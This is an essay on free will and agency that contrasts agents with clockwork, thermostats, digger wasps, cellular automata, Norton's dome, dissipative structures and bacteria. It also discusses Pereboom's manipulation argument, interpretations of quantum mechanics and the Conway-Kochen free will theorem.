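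For Kant, a turnspit lacks freedom because the past necessitates its motion, not because someone winds it up. He says that even if his own existence depended on no outside cause, not even God, he would still not be free, because the past would still necessitate what he did. He later brings in a maker, arguing that if human beings existed in time as things in themselves, they would be like the automata of the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson, with the ultimate cause of their movements in "a foreign hand". But predetermination is enough for his argument without the maker.

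So far this resembles the consequence argument, but Kant held that every human act, as an event in time, is determined, because exempting any would hand people over to "blind chance". He thought that someone who knew all of a man's motives and circumstances could calculate his conduct as reliably as an eclipse, and that the man would still be free. On his view, a theft necessarily results from the past, but the thief also exists outside time, as a thing in itself, and as such gives himself the character that the theft expresses, so he could have refrained. It is hard to see how a choice outside time could be responsible for a chain of causes that began before the thief was born. Kant admitted that his solution involved great difficulty, but doubted that anyone had an easier one.

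### Three altered clocks

We can test the features by changing them one at a time. To remove predetermination, we can replace the pendulum with a radioactive sample and a detector, so that the second hand moves one step each time an atom decays. If the sample averages one decay per second, the clock should register about 86,400 steps a day, give or take 294 (the square root of 86,400), so it will typically be about five minutes fast or slow after a day. Nothing fixes in advance when the next step will come, but this clock is no more an agent than the old one, so predetermination cannot be the only thing that keeps a clock from being an agent.

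A thermostat is less rigid than clockwork. Suppose it turns a heater on when the room falls to 19 degrees and off when the room reaches 21. At 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room is warming up or cooling down, so the thermostat's behaviour depends on both its surroundings and its own recent history. David Weissman, in *Free Will*, contrasts the inflexible autonomy of a light bulb with the adaptive autonomy of living things, but adds that feedback lets machines such as self-driving cars imitate the adaptive kind. Even with feedback, the thermostat can do only one thing given the temperature and the position of its switch. A compatibilist may still see a step towards agency here, though a very small one, since the thermostat responds to only one fact about the world.

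The need for winding is the easiest feature of clockwork to remove. Some watches wind themselves as the wearer's wrist moves, and some clocks run on small changes in air temperature. These devices still take in energy from outside, but so do people, who have to eat, so dependence on outside energy does not rule out agency.

### The wasp that repeats herself

An animal finds its own food and, unless God designed it, has no maker whose purpose it serves. It could still resemble clockwork by being predetermined or rigid. The digger wasp has become a standard example of rigidity. She paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone and comes out to fetch it. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again.

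*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times without her changing her routine. In 1931 H. G. Wells and two co-authors compared the routine to a set of cog-wheels, each setting the next one going. The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold the story in 1963, and Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett then made it famous in cognitive science. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett used it to describe a common fear about free will, which is that people are sphexish too, only less obviously.

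The evidence was mixed from the start. Fabre himself found another colony in which the wasps, after a few repetitions, dragged their crickets straight in. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp on three different days, and she abandoned the routine after four, four and seven repetitions. Wells and his co-authors mentioned the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as the cog-wheels, but Wooldridge left it out.

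In the most systematic test that Keijzer describes, Jane Brockmann (1985) moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated their visit to the burrow every time. Ten broke the loop by dragging the prey in from one of the new positions, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition may be useful. Brockmann thought it was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that can get stuck in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps, noticed that some of them use the visit to turn round.

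The popular story therefore exaggerates how rigid these wasps are. But whether a wasp repeats her routine or changes it isn't much evidence about openness. A wasp that goes in alone forty times may have been able to do something else each time, just as the open three-state machine could happen to go to A forty times in a row, and a wasp that changes her routine after four attempts may have a brain that guarantees the change. The results matter more to a compatibilist, because an animal that adjusts to repeated failure is at least a little closer to acting for reasons.

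### A fixed course with no shortcut

A clock's course is both fixed and monotonous, and the monotony may be part of why a clock seems so unlike an agent. A *cellular automaton* shows how varied a fixed course can be. It is a row of cells, each black or white, that all update at the same time according to a rule. In one called Rule 110, a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black. A black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black, and otherwise stays black. The table shows what happens if the automaton starts with one black cell.

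| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | □□□□□□■ |
| 1 | □□□□□■■ |
| 2 | □□□□■■■ |
| 3 | □□□■■□■ |
| 4 | □□■■■■■ |
| 5 | □■■□□□■ |
| 6 | ■■■□□■■ |

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, with a suitable starting row, can carry out any computation a computer can. It follows that no general method can tell us, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear. In many cases we can only run the rule and see. In the logistic map, a tiny measurement error ruins the forecast, but with Rule 110 we can know the starting row and the rule perfectly and still have no shortcut.

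Stephen Wolfram, who popularised these automata, has suggested that this is why human behaviour seems free even though definite laws govern the brain. That may well explain why it seems free, but every row of Rule 110 has exactly one successor, so the automaton fails the openness condition, as the pendulum clock does.

### Whose purpose?

Having a maker with a purpose seems to matter much less to agency than it first appeared. If a storm in a scrapyard threw together a working clock, the clock would have no maker and serve nobody's purpose, but it still would not be an agent. Parents may have a child because they want someone to take over the farm, and the child can still grow up to be a dentist. It is more worrying when the maker also makes sure that the purpose is fulfilled.

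Derk Pereboom uses cases of this kind to argue that determinism excludes responsibility. Buckareff (2025) sets out the argument in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. Professor Plum decides to murder Ms. White for selfish reasons, and does so. He meets four conditions that various compatibilists have regarded as enough for freedom. His decision comes from his character, he wants to have the desire that moves him, he is moderately responsive to reasons, and he can understand moral reasons and control his behaviour accordingly. But in each of four cases, something beyond his control determines his decision.

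| Case | What determines Plum's decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, which makes his reasoning more selfish |
| 2 | Neuroscientists created him and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time |
| 3 | Strict training at home and in his community made him selfish much of the time |
| 4 | He is an ordinary human being in a deterministic world |

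Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could explain why Plum would be responsible in one but not the other. If he is right, Plum is not responsible in Case 4, and neither is anyone else whose decisions are predetermined.

The obvious difference is that other people are using Plum in the early cases. Pereboom answers by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into being by chance and, like the scrapyard clock, has no designer. He thinks Plum would still not be responsible. If Pereboom is right about this case, Plum is excused because factors beyond his control determined his decision, not because the neuroscientists had a purpose.

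Philosophers sort the replies into two kinds. A *hard-line* reply, which Michael McKenna defends, accepts that the cases are alike but says that Plum is free and responsible in all of them, including Case 1. This view is consistent, since Plum meets the compatibilists' conditions in every case, but it means blaming him for a murder he would not have committed if nobody had pressed the button. A *soft-line* reply looks for a relevant difference between the cases.

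Buckareff gives a soft-line reply, arguing that Plum does not make a decision in Case 1 because his intention comes about through a deviant causal chain, like the one that opened the nervous climber's hand. In an example from Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and produces exactly the movements needed to carry them out. The man gets what he intended, but the neurophysiologist decides how his body moves. John Bishop called chains that run through a second agent's intentional actions *heteromesial*.

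On Buckareff's theory, an agent has to start the process that leads to an intended result and then guide it to the end. In Case 1, Plum starts the process, because he intends to make up his mind about Ms. White, but the neuroscientists guide it, because they make sure it ends in the decision they want. In Case 4, nobody takes over, so Plum guides the process himself. Determinism makes no difference on this view. If the button had only made the murder more likely, the neuroscientists would still have been in control.

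Outside help does not always have this effect. If a surgeon replaced damaged tissue in Plum's brain with a reliable implant that let him make decisions again, those decisions would be his own. The implant has no aims and works as part of him, whereas the neuroscientists impose a result they have in mind.

This distinction is plausible for Peacocke's neurophysiologist, who produces every movement. It fits Case 1 less well, because there the neuroscientists press a button before Plum starts deliberating and do not intervene after that. Pereboom compares the effect to hearing that the home team has lost, which can make people more selfish for a while without preventing them from making decisions. Buckareff answers that nobody uses the match result to guarantee a particular decision. That is true, but the difference is in what other people know and intend, and Plum's reasoning could be the same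 either way. Buckareff's explanation also does not seem to cover the machine without a designer, since it intends nothing and carries out nobody else's intentions, but Plum would have no more control over what it did to him.

Buckareff leaves Cases 2 and 3 open. He has some sympathy for both kinds of reply to them, and suspects that the argument would lose much of its force if it began with Case 2. But Plum most resembles a clock in Case 2, because his makers build him to work in a certain way and then let him run.

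Buckareff also notes that someone who agrees with Helen Steward could use his reply against him. If Plum does not act in Case 1 because the neuroscientists have already settled the matter, perhaps he does not act in Case 4 either, because the distant past has already settled it. Buckareff assumes without argument that determinism leaves intentional action intact. Anyone who uses Steward's view against him must still answer Randolph Clarke's objection to it.

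### Which feature matters

On the two-part account of volition, a clock with a predetermined course lacks volition, no matter who built it or how cleverly it responds to its surroundings. Kant was right that moving the causes inside the clock would not help. The clock driven by radioactive decay also lacks volition, even though its course is open, because nothing about the clock fixes when its hand will move. Making it more flexible, letting it wind itself or taking away its maker would not change that. Defenders of the account therefore cannot explain what an agent is just by listing how it differs from clockwork.

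For a compatibilist, the important feature of clockwork is its rigidity. The conditions that Plum meets mostly concern how his decisions depend on his character, his desires and the reasons he can recognise, and a clock has none of these. A wasp responds to more of its surroundings than a thermostat does, and a person responds to more than a wasp, so agency on this view may come in degrees. Compatibilists who prefer a soft-line reply to Pereboom also require that nobody else is controlling the process. An agent could meet all these conditions even if someone built it for a purpose or its every move was predetermined.

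## What separates an agent from a flow of energy

Like a clock, a person runs on energy from outside, which may suggest that people only pass on what they receive. Weissman describes a view of this kind, in which nature began with a fixed stock of energy and motion that nothing has added to since. In this view, a person is like a windstorm, a brief stage in a process that began long ago, and only seems to change the course of that process.

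Weissman disputes this picture by distinguishing the total amount of energy from the forms it takes. If one person bakes a cake while another brews coffee, the total energy stays the same, but that does not explain why one of them ended up with a cake. Arrangement matters too, as when a team lines up the same players differently against different opponents. People's habits, skills and aims also shape what happens to the energy that passes through them.

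This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people contribute nothing, but a determinist can accept it, because earlier arrangements of the world may have fixed the later ones. Weissman largely accepts this and defends *soft determinism*, the view that every choice has sufficient causes but the decisive ones lie inside the person choosing. On this view, people do redirect the flow of energy, but the openness condition need not hold.

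Weissman sometimes seems to make a stronger claim. He imagines a driver who swerves when a moose runs into the road. The driver's history prepared him to react quickly but didn't include the moose, so Weissman concludes that the encounter explains the swerve and the past does not. But the past that matters to determinism includes the moose, just as it included the starlight that caught Mary's eye. The same reply applies to a similar argument in *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology*, that the particles in people's bodies cannot determine what those people do later because people respond to information from outside.

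### Fuel and trigger

In *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will* (1873), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell argued that if energy is conserved in living bodies, an animal's soul cannot drive its body as a mainspring drives a watch. He thought the soul must act more like a steersman, who directs a ship without propelling it.

The comparison depends on the difference between fuel, which supplies the energy for an event, and a trigger, which releases it. A one-tonne boulder balanced 100 metres above a valley floor will release about 980,000 joules as it falls, though a one-joule push may be enough to start it. If the valley were twice as deep, the same push would release twice as much energy. As Maxwell noted, the work needed to start such a process has no fixed proportion to the energy released. His other examples include the spark that sets a forest alight and the word that starts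 a war.

A person getting out of bed uses chemical energy in their muscles. That energy can be traced back to the sun, but tracing it does not show whether it is up to them when they get up, which depends on what triggers the release of that energy. Describing people as channels for ancient energy therefore mostly misses the question of agency.

A trigger is not always an agent. Frost can loosen a boulder, but earlier weather may have determined when the frost would come. Being able to steer doesn't make something an agent either, since an autopilot can steer a ship.

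### A ball on a ridge

Suppose a one-kilogram ball rests on a ridge between two valleys, each ten metres deep. Ignoring friction, it gains about 98 joules of kinetic energy by the time it reaches the bottom, whichever way it rolls. It also gains momentum in the direction it rolls, while the ridge and the Earth beneath it gain the same amount in the opposite direction. Total energy and momentum are the same in both cases, so neither conservation law determines which valley the ball rolls into.

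The outcome can still be determined. If the ball starts slightly to the left of the top and nothing pushes it, Newton's laws of motion entail that it will roll left. These laws constrain much more than the conserved totals, and a world can obey both conservation laws whether or not it is deterministic.

An old objection to free will concerns a ball balanced exactly on top of a rounded ridge. If a mind outside the physical world wanted the ball to go left, it would presumably have to push it, which would add momentum and energy that came from nothing physical. The push could be extremely small, because the ball's distance from the top grows by roughly the same factor every second. If the distance doubles every second, a ball that starts a millionth of a metre from the top will be a metre away after about 20 seconds, and one that starts a thousand times closer will take only about ten seconds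 longer. But a ball with no displacement never leaves the top, so the mind must always do something to it.

Energy conservation is a serious objection to a will that acts on the body from outside physics. It does not affect Helen Steward's agents, which are animals made of ordinary matter. When a cat turns left, it pushes against the ground with its own muscles, using energy from its last meal, and turning right would also have conserved energy. We can still ask what made the cat turn left, but the answer does not have to involve any new energy.

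### Singular points

Maxwell thought that physicists were inclined towards determinism partly because they had studied stable systems, such as the planets. In a stable system, a small difference now makes only a small difference later. He drew attention to *singular points*, where an influence too small to measure can have enormous results. He believed that beings of higher rank have more of these points, but that even in a human life they are rare enough for much of what people do to be predictable. On his account, the doctrine of free will holds that at some of these points the self alone determines what happens.

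Maxwell's remarks on instability are mostly about prediction, and the logistic map is just as hard to predict even though each of its values fully determines the next. His essay gives us a reason not to infer from the regularity of the planets that human acts are predetermined, but no reason to think that they aren't.

*The Norton dome and the nineteenth century foundations of determinism* (van Strien, 2014) reconstructs a proposal that the French mathematician Joseph Boussinesq made in the 1870s. He looked for cases in which the equations of motion have more than one solution for the same starting conditions. In such a case the laws of mechanics allow several futures, and Boussinesq held that a non-physical "directive principle" determines which one occurs. In human beings, this principle might be free will. It would need no force, because it would only select among futures that the laws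 already allow.

Emil du Bois-Reymond, a German physiologist, objected that the force could become infinitely small but never zero. Van Strien thinks he misunderstood the proposal. Joseph Bertrand, another French mathematician, saw that the equations required no force but could not understand how a mind could affect a body without one. He also asked what would happen if a particle reached the critical point and the directive principle did nothing. Bertrand concluded that the equations must be slightly wrong, perhaps because real forces act in tiny separate impulses. Maxwell was more sympathetic. In an 1879 letter to the scientist Francis Galton, he described how a system could leave one path for another "without exerting any force or spending any energy".

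Boussinesq had more difficulty explaining how often such points occur. He thought they could arise between two atoms if the force between them had a particular form, with one atom circling the other for an indefinite time before moving off. But the slightest change in certain quantities would remove the effect, and he admitted that it was extremely unlikely to arise by chance. Since he needed it for every free act, he argued that living things provide specially prepared conditions, such as chemical instability, and pass them on to their offspring, which is a large assumption about organisms.

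### The mass that starts by itself

One of Boussinesq's examples was a particle at the top of a dome. He thought it unrealistic, because it ignores friction and the slight dent that the particle's weight would make in the surface. The philosopher of physics John Norton, in *The Dome*, describes a simple modern version. A point-like mass of one unit slides without friction over a dome whose surface drops away from the top according to the formula

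h = (2/3g) · r^(3/2)

Here r is the distance from the top along the surface, h is the depth below the top, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With this shape, gravity pulls the mass outward along the surface with a force of √r, so its acceleration is also √r. Both are zero at the top.

If the mass starts at rest at the top, it can stay there for ever, since r = 0 satisfies the equation. But so does this:

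- Until some time T, r = 0.
- After T, r = (t − T)⁴ / 144.

Six seconds after T, for example, the mass is 6⁴/144 = 9 metres from the top. The formula gives it an acceleration of 3, which is the square root of 9, as the law requires. Its speed is 6, so its kinetic energy is 18 joules, equal to the potential energy it has lost by falling. The mass obeys Newton's second law at every moment and energy is conserved, yet T can be any time and the mass can leave in any direction.

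This is easier to believe if we run the motion backwards. We can slide the mass up from the rim with just enough speed to stop at the top. It gets there in a finite time and can then stay put. Newton's laws also allow the reverse, in which the mass sits at the top for a while and then slides off. This does not work on a hemispherical dome, because a mass with just enough speed would take forever to reach the top. The ball on the rounded ridge stays where it is for the same reason.

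Norton's dome shows that Newton's laws do not guarantee determinism, and that a system can have more than one possible future even if no exchange of energy determines which one occurs. This answers the general objection that an undetermined future must violate conservation of energy.

The dome does not show that anything in our world is open. Norton accepts in *The Dome* (2008) that no such system can exist, because quantum mechanics rules out placing a mass exactly at the top and exactly at rest. Critics have also objected that the surface must be perfectly rigid, since any elastic give would destroy its special shape. Norton replies that textbooks routinely use similar idealisations, and that the example is about what Newtonian theory entails. He seems to be right on that narrower question.

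The dome is even further from meeting the source condition, because nothing in or around the mass determines when it will leave. Physics gives a half-life for a decaying atom, but Newton's laws give no probability that the mass will move within the next hour. Boussinesq could say that a directive principle chooses the moment, but the motion would look the same without one.

### Flames, storms and convection cells

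Living things take in energy, use it and give off heat, but so does a candle flame. In *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020) argue that organisms belong to the same broad class as flames and storms. Members of this class, called *dissipative structures*, are organised patterns that last only while energy flows through them.

It may seem odd that order can arise from a process that uses up energy. *Entropy* is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become unavailable for work. The second law of thermodynamics says that the total never decreases, but the entropy of one part of the world can. The change in a system's entropy is

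dS = dᵢS + dₑS

where dᵢS is the entropy that processes inside the system produce, which is never negative, and dₑS is what the system exchanges with its surroundings. If a system produces five units and sends out six, its own entropy falls by one while its surroundings gain six, so the total still rises by five.

A *convection cell* forms when a shallow layer of oil is heated enough from below. With gentle heating, warmth spreads upwards through still oil, and small disturbances die away. Above a certain temperature difference, one kind of disturbance grows instead, and warm oil rises, cools at the surface and sinks again, often in a pattern of hexagons. A given cell may turn clockwise or anticlockwise. According to Kondepudi and colleagues, tiny movements in the oil or small imperfections in the surrounding plates determine the direction. The cell is much like the ball on the ridge. Whether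 or not earlier events fixed those tiny movements, the cell did not choose its direction, because it did not exist until the oil began to turn.

A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax it burns, and its rising hot gases draw in fresh air. A hurricane takes up water vapour from a warm sea. As the vapour condenses, it releases heat, which makes the air rise and draws in more moist air below. Both help to keep themselves going, so they look a little more like organisms than a clock does.

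Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, think the resemblance is limited. Dissipative structures tend to use up the difference in temperature or concentration that sustains them, as when a hurricane cools the sea beneath it. Their form also depends entirely on what drives them and what they consist of. The hexagons come from the heating and the properties of the oil, so no self organises them, even though we call the process "self-organising". This makes it hard for them to meet the source condition, which requires a system that can itself settle what happens.

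### Beads that move towards their energy supply

Some dissipative structures behave in ways that look purposeful. Kondepudi and his colleagues put metal beads in a dish of shallow oil and applied a high voltage between a grounded metal ring in the dish and an electrode above it. Electrical forces pulled the beads into branching strings, or "trees", that stayed in contact with the ring. Charge from the electrode built up on the oil's surface, and the trees moved through the dish collecting it. The resulting current through the trees produced the forces that held them together.

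The trees also repaired themselves. After the experimenters broke them up with an insulating rod, the beads formed new trees, sometimes with quite different shapes, that carried about the same current as before. When a disturbance reduced the current, several trees would move in coordination until it recovered. In some experiments with two swinging trees, one compensated when the other could not move freely.

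In a second system, pellets of benzoquinone floated on water. As they dissolved, they changed the surface tension around them, which pushed them along. The pellets gathered into flocks that moved towards fresher water, where they could dissolve faster. The flocks also moved towards hot probes and away from cold ones. If one pellet contained iron, the flock could follow a magnet too weak to have much effect on a single pellet.

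Kondepudi and colleagues call this behaviour "foraging" and describe it as directed towards higher entropy production. For the beads, the rate of entropy production is the voltage times the current, divided by the temperature. Since the voltage and temperature stay nearly constant, the claim is that the trees settle into arrangements that carry more current. By contrast, a constant voltage heats an ordinary resistor, which increases its resistance and reduces the current.

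The experiments show that a system can seek out the energy it needs and repair itself without being alive, but not that the trees are agents. Kondepudi and colleagues explain the movement by the electric current and the flow of the oil, and their explanation doesn't require that a tree could have gone somewhere else in exactly the same circumstances. If anything, the trees are a reason not to credit a system with volition just because it moves toward its own power supply.

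The paper uses the results to argue that organisms have more in common with dissipative structures than with machines. In a clock, producing entropy is wasteful because friction uses up energy that could have moved the hands. A tree of beads, like an animal, needs entropy-producing processes to exist. This difference from machines is real, but it does not help a flame or a storm to settle what it does.

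### What falls apart without food

*Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) compares a bacterium with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre monitors millions of sensors, forecasts demand and calls up reserves to keep the supply steady. It also depends on the supply it regulates, since its backup generators would eventually run out in a long blackout. But its copper wires and silicon chips would survive without power, and it could resume work once the supply returned. A bacterium's activity continually replaces the membrane and enzymes that make that activity possible, so the bacterium disintegrates when it runs out of energy.

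Even the simplest bacterium is too complicated to show clearly how such an arrangement works, so Terrence Deacon devised a theoretical model called the *autogen*. It resembles a virus but can rebuild itself without invading a cell. The model combines two processes that would each stop if left alone.

1. Two kinds of molecule, A and B, are catalysts for each other. A speeds up the production of B from raw materials in the surrounding fluid, and B speeds up the production of A.
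2. The numbers of both grow faster and faster. On its own, this process would stop when the raw materials ran out or the catalysts drifted apart.
3. The reaction also produces a by-product whose molecules fit together into a closed shell, much as a crystal grows. On its own, shell-building would stop when there were too few of these molecules nearby.
4. Because the reaction keeps supplying shell molecules, shells are most likely to form where it is running fastest, and so they tend to enclose some of A and B.
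5. Inside a closed shell, the reaction stops for lack of raw materials. But the catalysts can no longer drift apart, and the raw materials outside remain unused.
6. If the shell breaks where there are enough raw materials, the reaction starts again and produces a new shell. If the contents have scattered, it may produce more than one.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas use the model to distinguish *terminal* processes from *target-directed* ones. Sugar spreading through tea is terminal, because it continues until no further change in that direction is possible. The autogen stops earlier, in a state that preserves its ability to start again, and tends to return to that state after damage. They argue that this makes the autogen directed towards an end without the future influencing the present.

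In *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021), García-Valdecasas adds that purposive activity needs a beneficiary. A flame's activity happens to prolong the flame, but no individual benefits from it. The autogen is supposed to be such an individual, because its processes preserve their relationship to one another even when all its molecules have changed.

Unlike a convection cell, the autogen is a distinct system that we can describe as repairing *itself*. It is less clear that anything is good *for* it, since we can describe all six steps in ordinary chemical terms without mentioning a benefit. The model also doesn't require openness. If the positions and movements of the molecules determined exactly when a shell would close, the shell would still protect its contents, so a system can maintain itself without settling what it does.

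### Eight criteria for an agent

In *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022), Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell give a longer list of what an agent needs. They want to show that a whole organism can cause what it does without having any non-physical powers. They consider each of the following criteria necessary, although organisms can meet them to different degrees.

| Criterion | What it requires | Main concern |
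|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary, such as a cell membrane, that keeps the inside different from the outside | Self-maintenance |
| Persistence | A pattern that lasts while its material changes | Self-maintenance |
| Endogenous activity | Activity that comes from inside, so that stimuli adjust it rather than drive it | Self-maintenance |
| Holistic integration | Parts that constantly affect one another, so that no single part determines what the whole does | Self-maintenance |
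| Low-level indeterminacy | Physical details that do not fix what happens next | Openness |
| Multiple realisability | Effects that depend on a larger pattern, which many different physical details could produce | Control by the whole |
| Historicity | A structure that evolution and learning have shaped | Reasons for acting |
| Agent-level normativity | Outcomes that are good or bad for the whole organism | Reasons for acting |

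Bacteria that swim towards food illustrate most of the list. A receptor on the surface detects the food and starts a chain of chemical signals, which controls the whip-like flagella that move the cell. This process is more complicated than a thermostat's because the cell's metabolic state changes how the chain works, so the same food can produce different behaviour. The bacterium also takes account of temperature and acidity, and it responds to whether the concentration of food is rising or falling as it swims, rather than to the amount at one moment.

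Potter and Mitchell conclude that the whole bacterium, rather than one chemical pathway inside it, causes the swimming. They also think the food means something to the bacterium, because its ancestors survived by swimming towards such food. The meaning belongs to the whole cell, since it was whole cells that survived or died. A hurricane has no comparable history, because earlier storms did not leave descendants that were better at finding warm water.

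These considerations make a bacterium a much better candidate for a source than a storm. But an integrated system with a long history could still be deterministic. Endogenous activity, for example, shows only that the surroundings alone do not determine behaviour, and the organism's state and surroundings together still might. Low-level indeterminacy is the only criterion on the list that directly excludes determinism, and Potter and Mitchell say it is not enough by itself to give the organism control.

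They think that multiple realisability lets organisms make use of the indeterminacy, because a nerve cell often responds to the overall pattern of its inputs and not to their exact details. But suppose a nerve cell fires whenever it receives at least ten signals within a short time. If chance makes the number fourteen instead of twelve, the cell fires either way. Chance makes a difference only near the threshold, when it makes the number ten instead of nine. So the better an organism is at ignoring physical details, the less likely it is that indeterminacy in those details will make its actions undetermined. And when a chance event does make the difference, the luck objection applies again.

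In a later doctoral thesis, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) argues that a decision can be both physically open and under the agent's control. The eight criteria alone do not establish this. Potter and Mitchell also do not claim that the criteria amount to free will, which they think requires the further ability to reason about one's own reasons.

### Six systems compared

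The table applies the two conditions for volition to six natural and artificial systems. "Disputed" can mean that people disagree about the physics or about what it takes to settle something. For the flame and the hurricane, the dispute is over whether chance events among molecules ever affect the larger pattern, but neither system would be a source even if they did. The source condition is a serious question only for the bacterium and the cat, because of Potter and Mitchell's arguments about organisms and Steward's about animals.

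| System | Openness condition | Source condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum clock | No | No |
| Flame | Disputed | No: wax, air and heat shape it |
| Hurricane | Disputed: an unpredictable path may still be predetermined | No: sea, air and heat shape it |
| Decaying atom | Yes on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, disputed on others | No: nothing about the atom fixes when it decays |
| Bacterium | Disputed: chance in its molecules may not affect what it does | Disputed: it maintains itself, but may not settle anything |
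| Cat | Disputed: the exact route to the mouse may be open | Disputed: the cat, earlier causes or chance may fix the route |

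## Whether physics and neuroscience leave actions open

A cat's route to a mouse is open only if physics leaves some events undetermined and those events affect what the cat does. Quantum mechanics is the main reason to think such events exist. Whether they ever change what an animal does depends mostly on how brains work.

### Three readings of quantum mechanics

Physicists describe a quantum system by its *wave function*, from which they calculate the chances of different results. When the system is left alone, its wave function changes according to a deterministic equation that Erwin Schrödinger found in 1926. But when a small system affects a large one, the equation can give more outcomes than anyone sees. For example, after the surgeon wired the judge's hand to a radioactive atom, the equation gives a wave function with two parts by noon. In one part the atom has decayed and the hand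 is up, and in the other neither has happened. People only ever see one of these outcomes, and physicists disagree about why.

On the textbook view, the wave function *collapses* when someone makes a measurement, meaning it jumps at random to one of its parts. Each part has a number attached, and the chance of getting the result for that part is the square of its number, so 0.6 and 0.8 give chances of 36% and 64%. Nothing earlier fixes which result occurs. In *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, Allori and Bricmont (2025) object that this view gives measurement a special role and leaves it unclear what happened before there were people to measure anything.

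In *spontaneous collapse* theories, collapse doesn't require a measurement. *Quantum Theory and Determinism* (Vaidman, 2014) describes one by Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, in which each particle's wave function shrinks to a small region at random moments, on average once every hundred million years. In a pointer made of 10²³ particles, the first collapse would therefore happen within about 30 billionths of a second. Because the particles are linked, that collapse leaves the whole pointer in one place. Vaidman reports that experiments have excluded the original version but not all of its successors.

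Louis de Broglie proposed a deterministic alternative in the 1920s, and David Bohm revived it in 1952. In Bohm's theory, particles always have exact positions, and the wave function guides them and never collapses. Whether the atom decays before noon depends on where its particles started. We cannot predict the decay, because our instruments are subject to the same uncertainty and cannot locate the particles more precisely than the usual quantum probabilities allow. Allori and Bricmont add that Laplace's demon could still know the positions, since it would not need instruments.

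In the *many-worlds* interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, Schrödinger's equation always holds and both parts of the wave function are real. The world branches, and each branch contains a judge who sees one result.

| Reading | The judge's hand at noon | Is this predetermined? |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | It goes up or stays down at random | No |
| Bohm's theory | It does what the particles' starting positions and the wave function entail | Yes |
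| Many worlds | It goes up in one branch and stays down in another | Yes, both results are |

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics does not satisfy the openness condition, even though it gives the judge two futures. The past and the laws of nature entail both futures, so neither he nor anyone else has anything left to settle.

Physicists have not agreed on an interpretation of quantum mechanics. *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers in 2025, and Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports the results. The Copenhagen interpretation, which is close to the textbook view, had 36% support, and spontaneous collapse had 4%. Many worlds had 15% and Bohm's theory 7%, so more than a fifth chose a deterministic theory. Only 24% thought their favourite interpretation was correct. Most supporters of Copenhagen regarded the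 wave function as information about likely results, so they may not think of collapse as a physical event.

Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, are more confident that determinism is false. They say that a 1964 theorem by the physicist John Bell seems to rule out hidden facts that would fix quantum results. This overstates the theorem, which excludes only *local* hidden facts, those that distant events cannot instantly affect. Bell's theorem does not rule out Bohm's theory, in which a particle's velocity can depend on where distant particles are at the same moment. They also dismiss the many-worlds interpretation because it does not explain why we experience only one result. A defender can answer that the observers in each branch experience only one.

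In 2025 an experiment by Sharoglazova and colleagues seemed to offer a test of Bohm's theory. They sent light along two connected channels into a region that a classical particle would not have enough energy to enter. They estimated the light's speed there from how quickly it spread from one channel to the other, and argued that Bohm's theory wrongly gives a speed of zero. Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet (2025) replied in *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"* that Bohm's theory predicts the same spread of light as standard quantum mechanics. They also calculated that the theory gives a nonzero speed once one allows for light leaking out of the device.

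The experimenters defend their claim in *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics* (2025). *Velocity of a Quantum Particle in a Classically Forbidden Region* (2026) traces the conflict to a plausible assumption that is false in both theories. The critics' case seems stronger to me, because a measurement cannot refute only one of two theories that predict the same results. Physics therefore allows an open future but does not establish one.

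### The free will theorem

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen tried to rule out determinism without relying on any particular reading of quantum mechanics. Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, argue that if experimenters have free will, elementary particles have some too. They start from three axioms:

1. **SPIN.** Physicists can measure the "squared spin" of certain particles in any direction, and the result is always 0 or 1. In three directions at right angles, the results are always two 1s and a 0.
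2. **TWIN.** Physicists can produce pairs of these particles that give the same result when measured in the same direction, however far apart they are.
3. **MIN.** Two experimenters, so far apart that no light signal could pass between them in time, can each freely choose what to measure, and neither's choice affects the result at the other end.

Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967 that a particle cannot have a result fixed in advance for every direction, because for some sets of directions every way of assigning 0s and 1s breaks the SPIN rule somewhere. This rules out the simplest way the past could fix how a particle will respond. Conway and Kochen use a smaller set of 33 directions, which they take from Asher Peres.

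This problem would not arise if the particle's result in one direction depended on which other two directions the experimenter measured along with it, but the twin particle rules this out. A second experimenter measures the twin in just one direction, and by MIN the twin's result cannot depend on which three directions the first experimenter chose. By TWIN, it must match the first particle's result in that direction. The twin would therefore need a predetermined result for each of the 33 directions, which is impossible. If the axioms are true, the past does not fix how the particles respond.

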